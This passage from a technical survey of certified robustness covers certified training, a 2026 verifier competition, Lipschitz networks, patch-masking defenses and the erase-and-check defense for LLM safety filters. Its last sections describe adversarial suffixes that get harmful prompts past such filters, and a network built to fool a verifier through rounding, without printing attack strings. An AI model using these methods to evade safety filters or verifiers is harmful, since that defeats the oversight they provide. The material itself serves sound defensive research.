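The table gives accuracy on clean images followed by certified accuracy, in percent. Melis and colleagues list the results in the first six rows. The last two rows are for networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for a 2026 verification competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The network in the last row has wider layers.

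| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
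| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen, wider | 85.37 / 60.28 | 57.74 / 34.60 | 41.89 / 28.35 |

TAPS and STAPS train the first part of the network on intervals and the rest on adversarial examples. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also uses a teacher, but matches the teacher's values in the last layer before the class scores.

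AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the first six rows in all three columns, but its leads of less than half a percentage point are too small to show that its objective is better. Kaulen's standard network, trained with the older MTL-IBP objective, has higher clean and certified accuracy than AD-CERT at 2/255. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is 0.35 points lower, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 points higher.

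Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-Dist, using the same teacher and AD-CERT's settings for both. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% and CC-Dist certified 59.80%. De Palma had reached 64.60% with CC-Dist using his own teacher, so most of this gap probably comes from the choice of teacher.

Kaulen and colleagues argue that such comparisons often mislead, because each method can balance clean and certified accuracy in different ways and papers usually report only one balance. They searched automatically for the best settings of several methods. Most methods did better than their designers had reported, and recent progress was smaller than claimed, especially at larger radii. SABR did best when clean accuracy had priority, and MTL-IBP did best when certified accuracy had priority.

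The results at 8/255 support them. Certified accuracy rose by 0.56 points from training on intervals alone to AD-CERT, though clean accuracy rose by about 5 points. Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant do better at this limit. One of them, SortNet, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.39%, while Salman and colleagues' smoothed classifier reached 24%.

To gain certified robustness, the AD-CERT student gives up 9.5 points of its teacher's clean accuracy at 2/255 and 4 points of its accuracy under AutoAttack. The student's accuracy under the worst attack is known to be between 65.08% and 68.39%, whereas the teacher's could be anywhere from about zero to 72.41%. At 8/255, the student loses almost 20 points of clean accuracy.

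### The 2026 verification competition

In July 2026, the competition ran thirteen verifiers on 3,373 problems in its main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time.

α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 problems. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two designers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679.

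SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry, runs projected gradient descent and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but produced only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Finding adversarial examples was therefore fairly easy, while most of the proofs needed more than a single round of linear bounds.

The comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed problems that basic CROWN could solve, and because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card. Almost a third of the problems concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 weights, so the winner's 94% success rate doesn't mean that verification is nearly solved.

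Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six certified networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, which adds up to 35 days of computation without an answer. For the wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, 14.33% of images remained undecided. That network's accuracy under the worst attack could therefore be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so its lower certified accuracy in the table doesn't prove that it is less robust than the standard one.

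### Putting an input transformation inside the verifier

If T can be written as a series of operations with sound bounds, a verifier can treat f(T(x)) as a single network whose first few layers are T. The verifier can then supply both parts of the proof, the bound on T and the proof about f.

A verifier can easily compute bounds through a blur, a fixed crop or a rescaling that averages neighboring pixels, because these are linear layers and linear bounds pass through them exactly. It can also bound rounding, because the rounded value never decreases as the input grows. JPEG compression consists mainly of a linear change of representation, rounding and a change back, so a verifier could include those steps too. Ladner and colleagues list support for the floor function, which rounds down, among PyRAT's features.

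The bounds may still be useless. With the bit-depth reduction described earlier and a limit of 8/255, a single set of intervals contains all 2^66,000 possible images, so a verifier doesn't have to check each one. But it does have to certify f against changes of 32/255 at 44% of the values, and the best networks in the table certify only about 36% of CIFAR-10's tiny images even at 8/255.

Quilting is even harder to bound, because the intervals would have to cover every patch that could become the closest one. For a diffusion purifier, the verifier would have to cover every possible random draw and propagate bounds through the same large network up to 100 times, with each pass widening the intervals.

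Some competition problems join an image-producing network to a second network and verify the pair. In one set, a generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Some of these pairs have 68 million weights, but they have only five inputs, so the set of possible pictures is much simpler than a perturbation ball in which every pixel can vary. These problems show that verifiers can handle such combinations, but they are weak evidence that verifiers could certify a purifier.

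### Rounding errors in verifiers

Rounding can make a verifier's certificates false, just as it can for randomized smoothing. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 10^17 + 1 rounds to 10^17 because the format can't represent the exact sum. So (10^17 + 1) − 10^17 gives 0, while (10^17 − 10^17) + 1 gives 1. The two expressions are mathematically equal, so a verifier that simplifies or reorders a network's calculations may prove something about a different function from the one the computer runs.

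Zombori and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They hid a mechanism in a network to change its predictions. Rounding inside the verifier removed the mechanism's effect from its calculations, so the verifier certified inputs that had adversarial examples. Slightly perturbing the network's weights defeated this trick, but Zombori and colleagues expected other tricks to work.

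The same year, Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error can make a verifier wrong even about networks that weren't designed to exploit it. They took already trained networks and searched for images whose margin was almost zero at the edge of the ball, where a tiny error can change the verifier's result. They found adversarial examples for images that a complete verifier had declared robust.

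The remedy is to use the interval arithmetic that Jin and colleagues proposed for certified radii, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The intervals must also allow for rounding in the deployed network, which depends on the order in which it adds numbers. PyRAT's designers claim this kind of soundness for their verifier on an ordinary processor, but make no such claim for graphics cards, which the fastest verifiers use.

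Rounding also complicates judging the competition. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a small tolerance, so one verifier could correctly conclude that no adversarial example existed while another scored for finding one. Since 2026, the altered input must obey the limits exactly, and the organizers run it through the network with one fixed piece of software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the verifier keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary can still depend on how the software rounds.

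The scoring can miss false proofs, because when verifiers disagree, a proof counts as wrong only if a competitor produces a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN may therefore have made more errors than the one counted against it. Two sets of problems address this weakness. One contains adversarial examples that its designers planted where gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find them, and the other contains networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers.

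Some "robust" verdicts in the competition are not proofs. SobolBox samples many inputs and can report a property as true if it finds no violation, a method its designer describes as unsound. The organizers eventually want verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Larger networks

The competition includes one full-sized image classifier, VGG-16, which has 138 million weights and takes ImageNet photographs as input. The 18 problems for VGG-16 range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.

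Transformers, which underlie most current language models and many image classifiers, are harder to bound because they multiply computed values together, and linear bounds can only approximate these products. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. Their designers also replaced layer normalization, a standard component, with one that is easier to bound. These networks classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the problems allow changes of only up to 1/255.

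The certified-training results above come from seven-layer networks on images of at most 64×64 pixels. Smoothing has no comparable restriction, since Carlini and colleagues applied it to BEiT on ImageNet, though their guarantees cover only ℓ2 changes.

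## Networks built with a limited Lipschitz constant

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN has to analyze the network again for every image. If a network is built to have a known Lipschitz constant, that constant limits how much the class scores can change for a given change to any image. The gap between the two highest scores then gives a certified radius after a single forward pass. Most of these networks certify ℓ2 changes, as Gaussian smoothing does, but their certificates are deterministic.

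### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an image x, and suppose that F has Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2 distance:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

Suppose "panda" has the highest score and leads "gibbon", the runner-up, by a margin M. To make "gibbon" win, an attacker has to lower the panda score by some amount a and raise the gibbon score by some amount b, with a + b at least M. The list of scores then moves by at least √(a² + b²). For a given total, this is smallest when a and b are equal, so the list moves by at least

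√((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2.

If a network has Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm, changing its input by δ moves its vector of class scores by at most L · ‖δ‖. The gap between any two scores therefore changes by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. If the top score leads every other score by at least M, no change with ‖δ‖ < M/(√2·L) can alter the prediction.

With L = 1 and M = 0.4, the certified radius is 0.283. Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. A margin of 0.4 is easily enough for 36/255 and barely enough for 72/255, while 108/255 requires a margin of 0.6. These radii allow only small changes. Within 36/255, an attacker can change one pixel value by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 values by one step each.

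Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't enlarge the radius, because L grows by the same factor as M. Using a different norm changes only the factor √2. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem for general ℓp norms, and *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the factor as 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2, because a single change to the input can lower the top score by L · ‖δ‖ and raise the runner-up by the same amount.

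The certified radius is exact only if the margin shrinks at the fastest permitted rate all the way to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Networks usually change more slowly in places, so the certificate usually understates their robustness.

### Multiplying the constants of an ordinary network

Nearly every ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant, though *Lipschitz Thinking* lists attention layers, the main component of transformers, as an exception. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so designers multiply the constants of the individual layers instead. The constant of a linear layer with weights W is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1.

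The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is always a valid upper bound, but it can be far too high. For example, a network might have two inputs and ten linear layers with ReLUs between them. The odd-numbered layers multiply the first value by 3 and divide the second by 3, and the even-numbered layers do the reverse. Each pair of layers cancels out, so positive inputs pass through unchanged and the network's true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 3, so the product is 3^10 = 59,049. With that bound, a margin of 0.4 certifies a radius of 0.0000048, about a thousandth of one brightness step in a single pixel value, instead of 0.283.

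Real layers don't cancel this neatly, but the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most, and the product of their Lipschitz constants doesn't account for this. As *Lipschitz Thinking* points out, the certificates could remain small even with a better estimate, because ordinary training does nothing to push the decision boundary away from the images.

### Layers that preserve length

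If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product of the constants is at most 1 however deep the network is. The simplest way to do this is to divide each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they stretch any input. But the layer may then shrink differences in most other directions. If each of ten layers shrinks the difference between two images to 80% of its size, only about 11% of it reaches the class scores, and the margins shrink too.

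An *orthogonal* layer avoids this because it preserves the length of every vector: ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖. It rotates or reflects its input without stretching or shrinking it. In BRONet, Lai and colleagues build each such layer from a table of freely adjustable numbers V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. This W splits the input into a part that the columns of V can produce and a part perpendicular to them, then reverses the sign of the first part. With V = (1, 1), for example, W turns (3, 4) into (−4, −3), and both have length 5. W is orthogonal whatever V is, as long as the columns of V are independent, so training can adjust V freely without affecting the constant. For convolutions, BRONet applies the same formula separately at each frequency of a Fourier transform, because making each small filter orthogonal would not make the convolution orthogonal.

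Some earlier methods, such as SOC, only approximate an orthogonal layer. SOC cuts off an infinite series after a few terms. Lai and colleagues cite a finding that this can leave a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1, which would make the certificates too large. If the constant were 1% too high in each of 20 layers, the product of the constants would be 1.22, and every reported radius would be 22% larger than the radius that can be proven.

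The choice of activation function also matters. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it turns (−0.3, 0.5) into (0, 0.5) and loses the first value. Lipschitz networks often use MaxMin instead, which sorts each pair of values in descending order and here returns (0.5, −0.3). MaxMin is nonlinear but preserves the vector's length.

*LipNeXt*, a 2026 successor to BRONet, drops convolutions. Its designers prove that a convolution on a single channel (one grid of values), with wrap-around at the edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the grid and, if the entry is −1, flips its signs. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each direction, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

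### Training for larger margins

A network with L = 1 can't raise all its margins indefinitely, because its scores can differ only slightly between a panda and a gibbon that look alike. Lai and colleagues therefore argue that training should not keep enlarging the margins of images that are already safe. Their loss includes the factor (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class after that class's score is lowered. The factor approaches zero as the margin grows, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for other images.

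On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the training loss raised the median certified radius modestly, from 0.258 to 0.284. An earlier loss that rewarded larger margins on every image reached 0.275.

### BRONet and LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Cayley is an older orthogonal layer, and AOL rescales the weights to keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1 without forcing them to be orthogonal. The last two networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

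| Network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026), small | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
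| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Adding generated training images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by almost 8 points. The choice of layer mattered less. When Lai and colleagues trained similar networks with seven kinds of layer and the same generated images, certified accuracy at that radius ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Without the generated images, making LipNeXt larger improved its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which its designers attribute to the small dataset.

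Results on ImageNet are much lower:

| Network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 | – |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for 1.0 | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

The two LipNeXt rows describe different networks, so a defender who wants the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 has to accept 41.0% clean accuracy. At 36/255, LipNeXt is only half a percentage point ahead of a BRONet with less than a twentieth of its weights, though that BRONet was trained with 2 million generated images. There is stronger evidence that larger networks help at radius 1.0, where widening the layers from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy on a 400-class subset of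 ImageNet from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at around 64 layers.

### Compared with randomized smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two best defenses against ℓ2 changes. On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images. At radius 1.0, LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network, certifies 22.4% of images, compared with 37% for Cohen and colleagues' original smoothing method and 54.3% for smoothing with one-step diffusion denoising. Smoothing with a denoiser also classified 82.8% of clean images correctly at its lowest noise level, while no Lipschitz network in the table exceeds 57%.

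The approaches are closer on CIFAR-10. One-step denoising reached 63.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, so it has at least 63.0% at the smaller radius of 108/255, where LipNeXt reaches 55.8%. At 72/255, one-step denoising is between 63.0% and the 76.7% it reached at radius 0.25, a range that includes LipNeXt's 68.6%. Both methods used images from outside the CIFAR-10 training set. One-step denoising used a much larger image collection, and LipNeXt used generated images.

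A Lipschitz network needs one forward pass to certify an image, whereas smoothing typically needs ten thousand or more. A system can therefore compute a certificate for every image it receives, and researchers can certify a whole test set instead of a sample. The result is also deterministic, so it doesn't carry smoothing's 0.1% chance of a false certificate, and an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image again. The proof still assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding needs the same care as in other certificates.

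The Lipschitz network is the more practical choice for a service that must answer immediately and faces only very small ℓ2 changes. Smoothing is much better for ImageNet photographs and a radius of 0.5 or more, if the defender has the time and computing power to run it.

### Adapting a certified network to medical images

Hospitals rarely have enough images to train a certified network from scratch, so they would have to adapt one trained on general photographs. Ordinary adaptation can ruin the certificate. LoRA, a popular method, adds a small trainable correction to a layer's weights, after which the layer is generally no longer orthogonal. If the corrections raise the Lipschitz constants of twelve layers from 1 to 1.1, their product rises to 3.1 and every certified radius shrinks to less than a third of its original size.

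*Quantum-inspired orthogonal adapters for certifiably robust medical image classification* (2026), by the company EigenOrbit and dermatologists in Trieste, adds orthogonal layers to an existing network. Each layer is a circuit of rotations, which each turn two values by an adjustable angle. Rotations preserve length, so the network keeps its original Lipschitz constant whatever the angles are. A layer with 2,048 values needs 11,264 angles, instead of the 4.2 million weights of a full matrix. The number of angles matches 11 rounds of 1,024 pairs. The circuit's design comes from quantum computing, but it runs on ordinary hardware.

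The company's announcement in Business News This Week gives results for a BRONet trained on ImageNet and adapted to diagnose hair loss from magnified photographs of the scalp:

| Adaptation | Accuracy, no attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal adapter | 80.4% | 63.8% | 20.4% |
| LoRA | 71.5% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 35.6% | 0% |

The adapter's ordinary accuracy is about two points lower than that of full fine-tuning, but it certifies nearly twice as many images at 36/255. This is what one would expect if the other methods let the Lipschitz constant grow. It would have been more informative to compare the adapter with retraining BRONet through its own tables V, which would keep the orthogonal layers orthogonal while allowing far more adjustment than the adapter does. The announcement describes standard fine-tuning as changing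 the constant, so the 35.6% probably doesn't come from retraining through V.

The study is also small. The diagnosis images come from 143 patients, and a second task, judging whether one form of hair loss is active, used images from 57. EigenOrbit lists patient-level validation as a next step. If photographs of the same person appeared in both the training and test sets, accuracy on new patients could be considerably lower. Fewer certified predictions would then be correct, though the certificates themselves would remain valid.

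The announcement motivates the work with slight rotations, second photographs and recompressed files, but the certificates cover hardly any of these. If recompression changed every value of a 224×224 color photograph by one brightness step, the change would have an ℓ2 length of 388/255, more than ten times the certified radius of 36/255.

### Putting a transformation in front

As with any certified classifier, putting a transformation before the network divides the certified radius by the transformation's Lipschitz constant. A transformation with constant 1, such as a blur, therefore leaves a radius of 0.283 unchanged. The blur may still reduce the margin by removing detail the network could have used, so the designer would normally train the network on blurred images.

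The calculation also includes routine preprocessing. Many image classifiers subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the division multiplies distances by 4, and the radius falls from 0.283 to 0.071, too small for even the 36/255 test. Leaving this step out of the calculation would make the reported radius four times too large.

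No one has a usable Lipschitz constant for quilting or a diffusion purifier, so there is no proven bound on how far the purified image can move when an attacker changes the input. Software would still compute a radius of 0.283 from the network's margin of 0.4 and constant of 1, but that radius applies to changes in the purified image, and the attacker changes the image before purification.

Even without an attack, a purifier's randomness can move an image farther than the certified radius. In Yuezhang and Wei's measurements on CIFAR-10, different random draws scattered the purified versions of nearly identical images more than eleven times as far as the radius of 0.283. The certificate for one purified image therefore usually doesn't cover another purification of the same image.

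## Erasing parts of the input and checking every version

Most of the certificates described so far cover small changes spread over a whole image. A sticker on a road sign can completely change one small area, and an attacker can add words to a written request without changing the rest. In both cases, deleting everything the attacker added leaves an input the attacker has not influenced. The defender doesn't know which part to delete, but can try a finite list of deletions that is certain to include the right one.

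### Adversarial patches

An *adversarial patch* is a small region of an image, usually a square, that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with any pixel values. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) note in *PatchCleanser* that an attacker can print such a patch and attach it to an object, without editing the image file.

Limits on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance don't suit patch attacks. On a 224×224 color image, a 32×32 patch covers about 2% of the pixels, or 3,072 values. Switching all of them from black to white produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 55, while Gaussian smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.91. Testing every possible patch is also infeasible, because there are 37,249 positions and 256^3072 possible contents at each.

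PatchCleanser blanks out parts of the image with square masks. It uses only a few mask positions, so each mask has to be wider than the patch. For an image of width n, a patch of width p and k mask positions along each side, the distance s between neighboring masks and the mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up, and m = p + s − 1.

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, this gives s = 33 and m = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts anywhere from pixel 0 to pixel 32 ends by pixel 63, so the first mask hides its full width. The second mask does the same for patches that start at pixels 33 to 65, and so on across the image. Using the same positions vertically gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks, and every 32×32 patch lies completely under at least one of them.

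With that mask in place, any attacked image with a patch at that position becomes identical to the clean photograph with the same mask, whatever the patch contains. Most input transformations have no usable bound on their output, but here the output is known exactly.

### Double masking

The network may give different labels under different masks, and the defender doesn't know which mask hid the patch. A majority vote isn't safe, because the patch may be visible under 35 of the 36 masks and produce the same wrong label each time. PatchCleanser therefore adds a second round:

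1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label and add all 36 masks to it in turn as a second mask. If the 36 results agree, return their label.
3. If no mask passes step 2, return the most common label from step 1.

The certificate requires the network F to give the clean image x its correct label y under every pair of masks a and b:

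F(x with a and b) = y.

A pair may repeat a mask, which is the same as using one mask. That gives 36 single masks and 630 pairs of different masks, for a total of 666 predictions.

Suppose an image passes this test, and an attacker then adds a patch. Let c be a mask that hides it. The algorithm returns the correct label wherever it stops:

- *Step 1.* One of the 36 agreeing labels came from mask c. With c in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under c, which the network labels y. The agreed label is therefore y.
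- *Step 2.* One of the 36 second masks is c, and it hides the patch whatever the other mask does. The network labels that picture y, so the agreed label is again y.
- *Step 3.* Suppose the most common label were wrong. Mask c gave y in step 1, so step 2 must have examined c. The patch is hidden throughout that examination, so every second mask gives y, and the algorithm would have returned y before reaching step 3. The most common label must therefore be y.

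The proof depends on the network only through those 666 labels, so it works for any classifier. The certificate is deterministic and holds even if the attacker knows the network and all the masks.

### PatchCleanser on ImageNet

The table compares PatchCleanser, using a vision transformer, with PatchGuard, an earlier certified defense. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on clean images and certified accuracy, in percent.

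| Square patch, share of pixels | PatchCleanser | PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1 / 66.4 | 55.1 / 32.3 |
| 2% | 83.9 / 62.1 | 54.6 / 26.0 |
| 3% | 83.8 / 59.0 | 54.1 / 19.7 |

Without a defense, the same vision transformer scores 84.8%, so PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. PatchGuard uses a network whose features each depend on a small part of the image. This limits how many features a patch can affect, but makes ordinary photographs harder to recognize.

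For a 2% patch, PatchCleanser classifies about 22% of the clean images correctly but can't certify them, because at least one pair of masks changes the label. Two 64×64 masks can hide 16% of the picture, possibly including the object. To reduce such errors, PatchCleanser uses networks fine-tuned on images with blanked-out squares, as *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains. Larger patches need larger masks, and certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and 20.5% for a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image.

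Using 36 masks took about 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of the images against a 2% patch.

The defender has to choose a patch size in advance. The proof holds only if the actual patch is no larger than that, but choosing a larger size lowers certified accuracy. Certified accuracy also depends on which patch shapes the defense covers. Xiang and colleagues used masks of six shapes to cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels. This certified 49.8% of 500 test images, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square.

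Two separate patches require one mask each, and certification then requires checking every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that would take 66,711 predictions. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two 1% squares and 63.2% for one 2% square.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that assign several labels to one image and describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for classifiers that assign only one.

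### Images that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image with a known label, and a deployed system has neither. The system may return the right label for an attacked image, but it can't prove that the label is right.

A defense can instead check whether every pair of masks gives the same label as the received image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that an attacked version of a certified image can't pass this check if the patch has changed the network's label. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which differs from the label of the received image.

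MRCert certifies that its answer would stay the same if someone added any single patch to the received image. Restoring the original pixels under the attacker's patch counts as such a change. The clean image must therefore get the same answer, even though the system never sees it. But a new patch on an image that already has one makes two, so MRCert uses up to four masks:

1. If every pair of masks gives the label of the unmasked image, return that label. Certify it if every set of three masks also gives it.
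2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose label stays the same when any two masks are added. Return that label, and certify it if some mask keeps its label when any three are added.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same when any two more are added, and return that label without a certificate. If there is no such pair, return the label of the unmasked image, also without a certificate.

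To see why the certificate in step 2 holds, call its mask a, and suppose someone adds a new patch that mask b hides. The label MRCert now returns must stay the same when a and b are added. Since b hides the new patch, and the certificate has already checked a together with every choice of three other masks, that label must be the certified one.

The table gives results on clean ImageNet images, in percent. The last column gives the share of images for which the answer is certified to stay correct under any single patch. VOT is based on smoothing. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies double masking to the image or to the network's intermediate features.

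| Method | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Still certified after any patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 16 pixels | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| VOT | 32 pixels | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

MRCert keeps PatchCURE's clean accuracy but certifies fewer clean images, because the network has to recognize them under three masks instead of two. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with real patches. Of the images where the attack fooled the undefended network, MRCert gave a correct, certified label to 35.1% with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches, while PatchCURE certified none. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about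 2.4 seconds per image.

The guarantee assumes that every input is a clean image with at most one patch, no larger than the stated size. An attacker who uses two patches could obtain a certificate for a wrong label.

### Erasing the end of a prompt

A language model receives a request, called a *prompt*, as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Many services check each prompt with a safety filter, a classifier that labels it harmful or safe. Attackers have repeatedly found ways past such filters, including ones that stopped earlier attacks.

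Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, consider an attacker who adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10^89 possible additions of 20 tokens. Their defense, *erase-and-check*, runs the filter on the prompt as received, then with the last token erased, then the last two, and so on up to d, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. For d = 20, this takes 21 checks, rather than one for every possible addition.

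The proof starts with a harmful prompt P that the filter flags. The attacker appends a string α of l tokens, where l is at most d, and submits P + α. Erasing the last l tokens leaves P. Since l is at most d, P is one of the versions the system checks. The filter flags P, so the system flags P + α, whatever α contains.

One flag is enough for erase-and-check because it only has to catch harmful prompts, whereas PatchCleanser needs its second round to determine which of several conflicting labels is correct.

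The certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to judge prompts, flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller network trained for the task, flagged all 120 harmful prompts in its test set, but a filter that misses up to about 2.5% of such prompts could do the same by luck. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, so DistilBERT may do worse on other kinds of harmful request.

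An attack on the DistilBERT filter alone reduced its detection rate to zero with 12 added tokens. Erase-and-check with the same filter has a certified detection rate of 100% on the test set, because one of the versions it checks is always the prompt without the added tokens.

### Additions elsewhere and false alarms

Proving the same guarantee for additions elsewhere in the prompt takes more checks. If the attacker may insert one block of tokens anywhere, the system has to try erasing every block of up to d tokens. If the attacker may scatter single tokens through the prompt, it has to try every set of up to d tokens. For a received prompt of 40 tokens, the number of versions to check is:

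| Added tokens | d = 3 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 118 | 611 |
| Scattered | 10,701 | about 620 billion |

With DistilBERT, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens took an average of 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took an average of 0.32 seconds at d = 2 and 28 seconds at d = 6.

More checks also give the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, 21 checks would produce a false alarm on 10% of harmless prompts, and 611 checks on 95%. The versions of a prompt are similar, so the errors aren't independent and the actual rates can be much lower. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, Llama 2 let through 97% of the safe prompts and DistilBERT 98%. When blocks could be erased from anywhere in the prompt, DistilBERT let through 98.3%, helped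 by training on safe prompts with parts erased. Llama 2 became less accurate, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens.

The certified detection rate is a poor measure of a filter's quality without a measured false-alarm rate, because a useless filter that flags every prompt has a certified detection rate of 100%. The certificate also doesn't rule out that added text makes a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues consider that harmless in practice, because users have little reason to get their own safe prompts rejected.

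Checking only some of the versions is faster but weakens the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues checked a random 30% of the erased versions and detected more than 90% of the prompts from one attack. The proof guarantees much less, because the one version certain to equal P is in the sample only 30% of the time. A different attack might succeed in the other 70% of cases.

### SmoothLLM's assumption about attack strings

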